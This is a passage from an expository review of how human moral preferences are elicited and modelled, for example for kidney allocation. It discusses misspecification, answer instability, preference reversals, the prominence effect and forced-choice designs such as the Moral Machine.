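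This explanation can be tested. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements in the circle, so if a person only ever uses consistent rankings, the three proportions cannot add up to more than 2. For Tversky's chain of five bets, the corresponding limit is 4. The five proportions for the student in the previous section add up to between 3.85 and 4.25, so even this student's choices are close to what a mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his co-authors found that such mixtures accounted for nearly all the data from their own new experiment.

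If the objection is right, the person may be consistent, but the Bradley–Terry model still fails because it cannot predict a circle even in the totals. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the standard formula, though researchers who want to know how people think still need to find out whether the preferences are circular or changeable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from bets, so it gives little idea of how often people's choices between patients form a circle.

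### When the model also chooses the questions

Misspecification can affect which data are collected as well as how the model fits them. Answering hundreds of comparisons is tiring, so some researchers use active learning, in which an algorithm picks each question by estimating how informative the answer will be. That estimate depends on the model class, so if the class is wrong, the algorithm may choose questions that suit a process the person doesn't use.

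Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated respondents. Because the researchers wrote the decision rule, they knew what the learner should find. The learner always fitted a linear model to the differences between two options, using 5 to 50 answers. For each set-up, the researchers simulated 50 respondents and checked the fitted models against 1,000 comparisons the learner had not seen.

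They compared three ways of choosing the questions. The baseline picked pairs at random. One active method generated 1,000 candidate pairs at each step and chose the one whose answer the current model predicted with the least confidence. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked the remaining uncertainty in the weights and chose the pair whose answer should reduce it most. When respondents used stable, noiseless weighted sums, both active methods beat random questions every time.

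The advantage mostly disappeared when the respondents used shallow decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules. Such a respondent might favour patients over 50 without caring about their exact age. A linear learner estimating the weight of age could then waste a question on patients aged 52 and 58, whom the respondent considers equal. With many features, the Bayesian method was only marginally more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. Accuracy was also lower when the features had many levels than when they had two, as one would expect if thresholds cause the problem.

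Two other kinds of mismatch had similar effects. In one, the importance of a feature depended on another feature, as when dependents count for more if the patient is young. Accuracy fell as the number of these interactions grew, though active learning kept its advantage when there were few of them relative to the number of features. In the other, respondents used features that the learner had no data on. As more features were missing, accuracy fell and the way the algorithm chose its questions mattered less.

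Asking more questions would not fix this. At best, active learning finds the most accurate linear model more quickly, and Keswani and colleagues observe that this model still has a relatively high error rate when the respondent uses a decision tree. They suggest letting the learner search linear models and trees together, but note that this makes it harder to choose good questions efficiently. They also cite earlier findings that data gathered by active learning are tied to the model that guided the collection, so someone who later suspects a threshold may find that the old questions are poorly suited to detecting it.

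These results come from random trees and made-up weights, so they cannot show how large the loss would be with real people. They do indicate that using active learning to ask fewer questions is risky before anyone has checked what kind of rule people use.

### Can choices reveal preferences at all?

Distinguishing what a person wants from the mistakes they make is harder than distinguishing one decision rule from another. If a respondent passes over a patient who has waited longer, they may not care about waiting time, or they may care but have missed it in the patient's description. A good model would correct the choice only in the second case.

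Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same ones. The respondent may choose perfectly and have wanted every result, including the one that came from overlooking a line. They may want the exact opposite and always choose the worst option by their own standards. Or they may want nothing and simply have habits. Each explanation predicts every choice the person will ever make, so collecting more choices cannot rule any of them out.

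Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would express an explanation, the three absurd explanations are all close to the simplest possible. The sensible explanation, that the person wants to do right by the patients but sometimes misreads the table, probably needs a longer program because it has to specify both the aim and the errors.

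The theorem is less limiting in practice than it sounds, because it applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply, and people make such assumptions about one another all the time. One fairly modest assumption is that respondents get easy questions right, which rules out a respondent who always chooses the worst option. If two patients differ only in that one would gain 20 more years of life, and the respondent picks that patient, the researcher can reasonably infer that the respondent counts life-years in a patient's favour. The researcher can then look for mistakes in harder questions, where tiredness or crowded descriptions might interfere. Asking people whether they made a mistake can also help, but this assumes that they know and will say so.

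Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to apply this kind of reply in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Their program learned how simulated people planned, including their biases, instead of assuming a particular bias. It still had to assume either that the people were close to rational or that their goals were known in some tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximate planner that made the learning possible introduced errors that outweighed the gain. The researchers recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

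### How wrong can the assumptions be?

If some assumptions are unavoidable, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Mathematicians have studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from actions, much as preference elicitation infers weights from choices. The standard methods assume either that people act optimally or that they make random errors, with worse actions being less likely.

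Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from these assumptions lead to faulty conclusions. Under the usual model of noisy choice, a wrong guess about how noisy people are does little harm, because it scales all the rewards up or down without changing their order. A wrong guess about how strongly people discount the future is more serious. As a simple parallel, suppose patient A in the kidney pair would gain 25 years and patient B 20. To someone who values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, those gains are worth about 14.5 and 12.8 present years, so the gap shrinks from five years to 1.6. A researcher who assumed no discounting could conclude that this person cares only a third as much about survival as they do.

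A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already shown in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, specially constructed biases can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. However, they also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, improving the model of how people choose is worth the effort because each improvement tightens the limit on how wrong the inferred preferences can be.

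A more flexible model class solves only part of the problem. Cousins and colleagues point out that a neural network, unlike a linear model, may well learn that someone counts dependents only as "any" or "none". But it would represent this threshold by a roughly equivalent calculation that nobody can read, so it would not explain the threshold's part in the decision. They propose restricting the class to procedures that people actually report, in which a person simplifies each feature and then compares the patients. Their models predict kidney allocation choices at least as well as earlier ones. Hoffman's reasoning implies that this accuracy cannot show that people follow those steps, so other evidence is needed, such as interviews and records of what people look at.

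## Do people give the same answer when asked the same question again?

A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If a respondent picks patient A on 86 occasions out of 100 and patient B on 14, a model that always predicts A is right 86 per cent of the time. To do better, it would need information about what was different on the other 14 occasions. Researchers who ask each question only once can't measure this limit. Boerstler and colleagues measured it by repeatedly asking the same people the same kidney questions over two weeks.

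### Ten sessions with the same patients

The researchers ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions of 60 scenarios. Study One described patients by decades of life to gain, child dependents, alcohol consumption and past serious crimes, while Study Two used the five features of the kidney pair. Every session included the same six scenarios. In Study Two, each of these appeared twice per session, so a participant who finished that study judged each one 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

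The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. They also excluded any session in which someone failed an attention check, such as by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. The remaining participants were probably more careful than average, so the results may overstate how stable most survey respondents' answers are.

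Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same question comes up again. It can't fall below 50 per cent, and someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59 per cent on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

| Scenarios | Responses favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study Two, three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
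| Study Two, the kidney pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, the other pair used in the interviews | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Study One, three easy pairs | 99.0–99.5% | 98.9–99.5% |
| Study One, two pairs meant to be controversial | 92.0–92.1% | 93.9–95.3% |
| Study One, the pair that did divide opinion | 59.0% | 89.7% |

Boerstler and colleagues say in their abstract that people changed their answers to controversial scenarios around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Their tables show a narrower range of 10.3 to 14.2 per cent for the four pairs that really divided opinion.

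Only five of the 52 people in Study Two never changed their answer on any of the six repeated scenarios. On the kidney pair, 20 people never changed their answer, while four scored below 60 per cent for stability, about what random answering would produce. These counts come from a table whose rows add up to 55 people, so they may be slightly off. Misclicks are unlikely to explain much of this, because people in Study Two had to confirm every choice and changed it less than 2 per cent of the time.

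Respondents favoured patient A in 63.2 per cent of responses. If every respondent had chosen A with that probability each time, average stability would have been about 64 per cent. It was 85.8 per cent, so the split comes mostly from disagreement between people whose own answers were fairly consistent.

Even so, with a stability of 86 per cent, a one-off survey can easily record an answer that the person would not give another time. Allowing for variation between people, if the same person answered the kidney pair on two randomly chosen occasions, the answers would differ about one time in five.

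### Did people change their rule?

Six repeated scenarios are little evidence about the other 54 or so in each session, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs in Study Two. Their main models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but they also used logistic regression, a linear method.

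Even a person who always followed the same rule would produce somewhat different models, because 60 answers are too few to identify the rule precisely. To measure how much the models would differ, the researchers simulated a respondent who always favours the longer wait and breaks ties by dependents, then life-years, obesity and work hours. This respondent judged the same scenarios as the participants.

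| Models compared (Study Two) | Agreement, random forests | Agreement, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the simulated person | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Different sessions of one real person | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different real people, all their sessions combined | 73.4% | 77.7% |

The simulated person's models disagree on 11.4 per cent of pairs, all of it due to estimation error because the rule never changed. Real people's models disagree on 20.4 per cent, so estimation error of the same size would leave nine percentage points unexplained. Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

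That reading is possible, but the simulated person also never made a random mistake. Someone with fixed weights who sometimes misreads a line would give a few misleading answers in each session, so the fitted models would agree less often. The nine points therefore mix changes of rule with random error. Separating the two would require simulating someone with fixed weights and realistic noise.

The simulated rule may also be unusually easy to learn. Waiting time has four possible values, so it alone decides about three-quarters of randomly drawn pairs. A person who balances all five features is probably harder for a model to learn from, and could look unstable for that reason alone.

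Consistency varied widely between participants. The most consistent participant's models agreed on 89.6 per cent of pairs, slightly above the simulated average. The least consistent participant's models agreed on 62.8 per cent, far below the lowest simulated figure of 82.2 per cent, so estimation error is very unlikely to fully explain that participant's result.

People agreed with themselves only about six points more than with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. The gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the comparison within a person used single sessions.

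### Who wavers, and on what?

The researchers tested three possible causes, including haste. If people changed their answers because they rushed, dropping the quick responses should raise stability. But it barely changed, from 93.1 per cent for all repeated scenarios in Study Two to 92.1 per cent for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the kidney pair, the median time was eight seconds for those answers and six for the usual ones.

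Another possible reason for changed answers was the number of features on which the patients differed, since more differences are harder to keep in mind. The evidence is thin because the six scenarios offered little variety. Still, one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the three controversial pairs did, and people's answers to it were 99 per cent stable.

The best-supported cause of changed answers was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54 (a measure of how well two rankings match, where 1 is a perfect match). Some of that correlation results from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers,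 including those to the repeated pairs. Alternating between A and B therefore brings their fitted scores closer together.

### Is it only close calls?

A defender of the standard method could reply that the Bradley–Terry formula already predicts consistent answers to easy questions and inconsistent answers to hard ones. Under the formula, a score gap of 1.8 means that a person picks the favoured patient 86 per cent of the time, and a gap of 5 raises that to more than 99 per cent.

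*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. Close calls take longer because the evidence builds up more slowly. If the researcher ignores the response times, this model is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

The reply shows that changed answers alone don't refute the formula, but it doesn't explain why the answers change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a researcher can often reasonably treat someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts as weakly preferring A. But it points out that models of noisy choice don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all, or from a response to something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

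The formula also assumes that each error is independent of the last. A person who chose A throughout the first week and B throughout the second would score 50 per cent, and so would a person who alternated, although the first probably changed their mind and the second probably never had a firm view. The published stability scores don't reflect this difference because they ignore the order of the answers. They also don't separate repeats within a session from repeats on different days, which would help to distinguish momentary wavering from a real change of mind.

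With a Spearman correlation of 0.54, closeness accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Some of the rest is measurement error, because 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of a person's stability, but some people may also be more erratic than others at the same score gap.

Boerstler and colleagues consider whether a person who changes their answer might be indifferent between the two patients. Such a person could decide in a stable way and still choose differently each time. The researchers respond that the patients themselves care who is chosen, so a tool that decides between them should at least represent the respondent's indifference.

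They also identify a practical problem that remains even if every changed answer is harmless noise. People answer hard questions least consistently, yet those answers are the most useful for training a model. An active learning algorithm that selects uncertain comparisons will tend to collect these inconsistent answers.

### Other moral judgements

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and asked again six to eight days later. They changed the names in the second round so that people would be less likely to remember the stories. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

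The ratings in the two rounds had an average correlation of 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues (2017). About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent (8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma) crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11 per cent moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. These rates are roughly similar to the one-in-five estimate for the kidney pair, though the scales are too different for a close comparison.

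Near-neutral opinions don't explain these reversals very well. Someone with such an opinion might move two points, from 3 to 5, but the average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to test whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, which would be less worrying. If they had, they should mostly have kept their new view. Instead, the odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for people who had reversed between the first and second. Only 16 per cent of participants reported changing their mind after thinking about the scenarios or discussing them, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Self-reports are fallible, but both results suggest that most of the changes were not reasoned.

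Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are far-fetched and designed to be difficult.

### People who rate AI outputs

Few studies retest people who compare AI outputs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, and their preference was the same in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). That looks less consistent than the kidney results, but the sample is very small, and participants could also answer "about the same", which gave them another way to change their response.

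Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of language model responses. They found 44 cases in which a person gave the identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases show how large the differences can be but not how common they are.

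Some judgements about AI text are more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they later saw the same pair again in the opposite order. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently because people don't have to decide which qualities matter more.

### Asking again

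The most direct remedy is to repeat some questions. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when the choices are clear or when 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable. For hard questions with serious consequences, such as who gets a kidney, they recommend asking the same people again at different times.

Repeating a question is better for detecting unstable answers than for correcting them. Suppose a researcher asks three times and keeps the majority answer. If a person picks A 86 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority will be A about 95 per cent of the time. If the person picks A only 62 per cent of the time, the majority will be A just 68 per cent of the time, and the researcher would have to ask about 45 times to reach 95 per cent. If the person has changed their mind between repetitions, the majority combines answers from the old view and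 the new one.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items to detect instability. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) instead looks for circular choices within a single session, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it needs no second round. However, this check would count someone who chooses by tallying features as inconsistent, even though they would make the same circular choices every time they were asked.

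### Timing the answers

Response times are easy to record, and quick answers often indicate strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to estimate how much better one option is than another. Because some people read faster than others and some questions are longer, the method compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. It uses only the order of the times, so the fastest answer in a group counts as the strongest preference, with no assumption about how much stronger it is.

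In simulations, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But the simulations also generated the response times, using formulas that made close calls slower, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with real people's response times.

The kidney data suggest that it would be difficult to identify unstable answers from response times. People took 11.4 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer to the kidney pair and 10.0 seconds when they kept to it, but individual times had a standard deviation of about ten seconds, so a slow answer is only weak evidence of an unstable one. A fast answer can also mislead, because someone who looks only at life-years may answer quickly without feeling strongly about the choice.

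### Asking how sure people are

Researchers can also ask people how strong their preference is. In the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59 per cent) when they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences were more stable, as expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

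The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their model only on the "much better" judgements, which made up 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had expressed a preference. Filtering like this makes the data cleaner by removing the hard cases, so a good score on the rest is not evidence that the model can handle close calls. An alternative is to keep the weak preferences but give them less weight, or to let the model predict that a person has no clear preference.

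Kaufmann and colleagues note that stated strength takes extra effort to collect and that people may not judge their own certainty well. Boerstler and colleagues did not ask about confidence or strength, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not measure confidence, so neither study can show whether people who felt sure were more likely to give the same answer again.

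## Does the form of the question change the answer?

A person can give the same answer every time, and that answer can still depend on how the researcher asks the question. A researcher studying how people weigh life-years against waiting time could ask them to choose between two patients, rate each patient separately, or say how much extra waiting would make the two equally deserving. A person with a settled preference should rank the patients the same way in all three cases. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), calls this requirement procedure invariance and reviews two decades of experiments in which it failed.

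Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of retrieving one they already have. In a comparison he borrows from Tversky and Thaler, values might be like body temperature, which people report with some error, or like the multiplication table, which they know. The experiments fit better with a third possibility, that a value often does not exist until someone asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic gathered much of the later evidence in a 2006 book, also called *The Construction of Preference*.

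Asking people what they prefer may always influence the answer somewhat. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form. The effect may not last, since Simon and colleagues (2008) argue that a constructed preference serves the decision at hand and does not bind later ones. A survey could therefore record a real preference that no longer exists by the time anyone uses the model.

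### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The main evidence is preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced it with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. One bet was safe and the other was a long shot. These are the answers of one male student, in points that he could convert to money:

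| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 400, with chance 35/36 | 1,600, with chance 11/36 |
| Lose | 100, with chance 1/36 | 150, with chance 25/36 |
| Average payoff | 386 | 385 |
| Times he chose it | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Lowest selling price | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

He had good reason to name honest prices. After he named one, a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played it. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only lose him a good sale. Yet his final price for the long shot was 165 points above its average payoff and 150 points above his price for the bet he preferred.

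Such answers can cost a person money. Suppose the experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then buys the safe bet from him for 400. He has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

In the largest of Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments, 173 students chose between imaginary bets in 12 pairs and priced each bet about an hour later. The reported figures are for six pairs with no bets in common, and the other six gave almost identical results.

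| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later priced the long shot higher 83 per cent of the time. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only 6 per cent of the time. Students reported equally strong preferences for their chosen bet whether or not they later reversed, so indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals.

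Random error is a poor explanation too, and Lichtenstein and Slovic could show this from the table. Suppose that both tasks measure the same true preference, which favours the safe bet in a share p of cases, and that people make independent mistakes in choosing and in pricing. The four percentages then determine p(1 − p), whatever the error rates:

p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

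But p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is one half. Even then, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, whereas one was about 14 times as common as the other.

Fourteen more students, including the one above, played for real money after long instructions. They saw every pair three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third. Six of them priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. For the pair that Slovic reports, 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher.

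Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, state that they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they started from 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, including the possibility that people behave oddly for psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, and other economists still found them after raising the stakes further.

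### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot needs a large one, and people don't adjust far enough, so they price it too high. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. One student explained that his view of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

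Their remaining experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people bid higher for the long shot than for the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio had no relation to how many chose it (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but had no comparable effect on bids. A linear model fitted to the choices would therefore show that losses matter and prizes hardly do, and one fitted to the bids would show the opposite. Each model could still accurately predict the kind of answer it was fitted to.

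In that experiment the students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and they reversed less often. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above the expected payoff, while buying prices averaged four cents below it. Some of this difference must come from the bets, since the earlier set included a $40 prize and the largest prize in the later set was $10.

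A reversal could also mean that people's preferences are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated circular preferences from failures of procedure invariance by also having people choose between bets and sums of cash. By Slovic's account, only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular. In the other 90 per cent, people valued a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing, and nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot. Slovic adds that "overpricing" means only that the price was high relative to the choice, and doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference.

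One reason for the overpricing may be that prices and prizes are both in dollars, which makes the prize easier to use when setting a price. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) replaced some cash prizes with non-cash prizes such as a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent, so the match between price and prize explains a good part of the effect but not all. Reversals also occur without bets. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of people chose the earlier payment, yet 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

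### Choosing favours the most important feature

Moral surveys seldom ask for prices, but they sometimes ask people to match two options by filling in a missing number that would make them equally good. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argue that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose between options than when they match them. Psychologists call this the prominence effect.

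In a well-known example, one road-safety programme would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first programme, which saved more lives. Others saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the first programme implied that they would prefer the second if the first cost $55 million. By this measure, only about 4 per cent favoured the first programme.

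A small change to the linear model expresses the idea. Suppose that a person who is matching compares two programmes by

gap = w₁ × (difference in lives) + w₂ × (difference in cost)

and that, when choosing, the same person multiplies w₁ by some number k greater than 1. If the person has just matched the programmes, the two terms cancel and the gap is zero. When they choose, an amount (k − 1) × w₁ × (difference in lives) is left over, so they pick the programme that saves more lives.

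Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, tested this prediction on 1,217 Swedish adults. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. The first treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1 per cent of patients. The second killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote 1.1 million was willing to spend an extra 100 million kronor in total to prevent about ten deaths. Later in the survey, participants saw the scenario again with their own figure included and had to choose between the two treatments. The other scenario involved a slipped disc and a 2 per cent risk of paralysis.

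| Share choosing the safer treatment | Cancer | Slipped disc |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish public | 90% | 94% |
| Priority-setting experts | 81% | 86% |

A Bradley–Terry model can fit a 90 per cent choice rate only with a score gap of about 2.2, more than four times the gap between patients A and B in the worked kidney example. The fitted model would show a strong preference between treatments that people had just said were equal.

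These percentages don't show that choosing changes the weights by much. If people value two options equally, even a slight consideration can lead them all to choose the same one, and "nobody dies" is an obvious example. Persson and colleagues accept that they measured how widespread the effect is, not how large. To measure its size, they suggest raising the cost of the safer treatment until people switch. They also had to exclude participants who gave the safer treatment no higher cost than the risky one, which removed nearly half the public sample in the cancer scenario. They think most of these were protest answers. Perhaps those people would not put a price on a life, in which case the matching question failed for them in a different way.

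Psychologists disagree about what changes between the tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared attractiveness ratings with buying prices for gambles, and found results that a change of weights could not explain. They favour a theory in which the question changes the process people use to combine the information. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option with the better main feature most when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option, less when they used rating scales, and least when they matched. On this account, asking for a verdict encourages people to use a rule that gives one, such as "take the safer one", while asking for a number encourages them to make trade-offs.

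The disagreement matters for anyone building a decision model. If only a weight changes, a researcher who knew k could convert answers from one form of question to the other. But if people switch from a trade-off to a lexicographic rule, a model of their choices may describe accurately how they choose but not how they would reason if asked for a number.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A pairwise comparison with two buttons gives people no way to say that the options are equal, that they can't decide, or that the difference between them shouldn't count. Matching lets people declare a tie. When people matched medical projects that helped men or women, between 88 and 95 per cent treated the two sexes as equally valuable. When they had to choose, over 80 per cent of them helped the women. A model fitted to the choices would include a clear weight for sex, which almost none of these people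 had endorsed.

The Moral Machine used forced choices throughout. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), who ran it, reported that visitors spared the young more often than the old by 49 percentage points. Visitors also tended to spare women over men and higher-status people over lower-status people, though less strongly. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the design had produced these preferences for unequal treatment. In several studies, they also let people say that the car should treat the lives equally. People overwhelmingly chose that option and wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status.

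The Moral Machine team defended its approach in a reply in the same journal. A general argument for forcing the choice is that a car with failed brakes will hit somebody, so "treat them equally" may let people avoid a decision the car can't. It is also the respectable answer, so people may give it without thinking about what it involves. These worries are fair, but they are weaker for kidneys than for cars, because a hospital can treat two patients equally by drawing lots, and someone who favours a lottery has answered the question. The Moral Machine answers may still be useful as tie-breakers for people who have already decided that a feature should count, but they cannot show whether people think it should.

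If preferences are constructed, neither version is automatically the true one. A picture of a child and a pensioner in front of a car draws attention to their ages, while the words "treat equally" draw attention to fairness. A designer who gets opposite policies from the two versions has learned that respondents care about both, and has to ask them directly which should decide what the car does.

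In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tried to model people who don't want to choose. They surveyed people about hypothetical kidney allocations and used the answers to test several mathematical accounts of indecision drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics. In one, a person is undecided when the two patients' scores are too close. In another, a person is undecided when each patient is better in some respect, however far apart the scores are. Others depend on how good or bad both options are.

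The kidney pair shows how these accounts can predict different choices. With the invented weights from the worked example, patient A leads by 0.5. Suppose that one respondent declines to choose whenever the gap is below 1, and another declines whenever each patient has some advantage. Both would decline here, but if patient A stood to gain 35 years instead of 25, the lead would grow to 1.3 and the first respondent would choose A. The second would still decline because B has waited longer. A survey without an option to decline would record both respondents as choosing A or B, and the fitting procedure would treat their hesitation as noise.

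The two respondents also want different things from an algorithm. The first might be happy with a coin toss between close candidates, while the second might want more information or a person to take over the case. An algorithm that always gives the kidney to the candidate with the higher score satisfies neither, because in 100 such cases it would give A all 100 kidneys, even though neither respondent thought A's lead was decisive.

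### Adding a third option

A choice between two options can depend on what else is on offer. Simonson and Tversky (1992) proposed that an option gains appeal when it lies between two extremes, and when the other options make its trade-offs look favourable. In one of their experiments, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When a third, expensive camera was available, 57 per cent chose the mid-priced camera and only 22 per cent the cheap one. Griffin, Liu and Khan (2005) note that even an option that is worse than another in every way, or that nobody can have, may change which of the original two people choose.

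In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, a third option can't change the odds between the other two. Each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^s, where s is its score, so the odds between A and B depend only on their own scores. In the kidney pair, those odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1. Suppose patient C is added, who resembles A but would gain only 22 years. C is worse than A, so nobody should choose C, but the comparison makes A look good and may draw people away from B.

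It is uncertain whether this happens with patients. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that inferior options often had no such effect when consumers saw pictures or experienced the products instead of reading numbers in a table. Kidney surveys present numbers in a table, so they resemble the conditions in which the effect is most likely. But they can't detect it because they show only two patients at a time, whereas the algorithm that uses the model ranks a whole waiting list.

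### Two ways to value a year of illness

Health economists face the same problem when they score a state of health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In the standard gamble, a person imagines living with a chronic illness and considers a treatment that would either cure them or kill them. The value of life with the illness is the chance of a cure at which they can't decide whether to accept the treatment. In the time trade-off, they say how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the illness, and the researcher divides that number by ten to get the value.

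Both methods are meant to measure the same thing, but the standard gamble usually gives the higher value. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone would need a 90 per cent chance of a cure to accept the gamble, and would accept eight healthy years in place of ten with the illness. Living with the illness is then worth 0.9 by the gamble and 0.8 by the trade-off, so curing it for ten years gains one healthy year by the first method and two by the second. If the same money could give another patient a year and a half in full health, the choice of method determines which patient gets treated.

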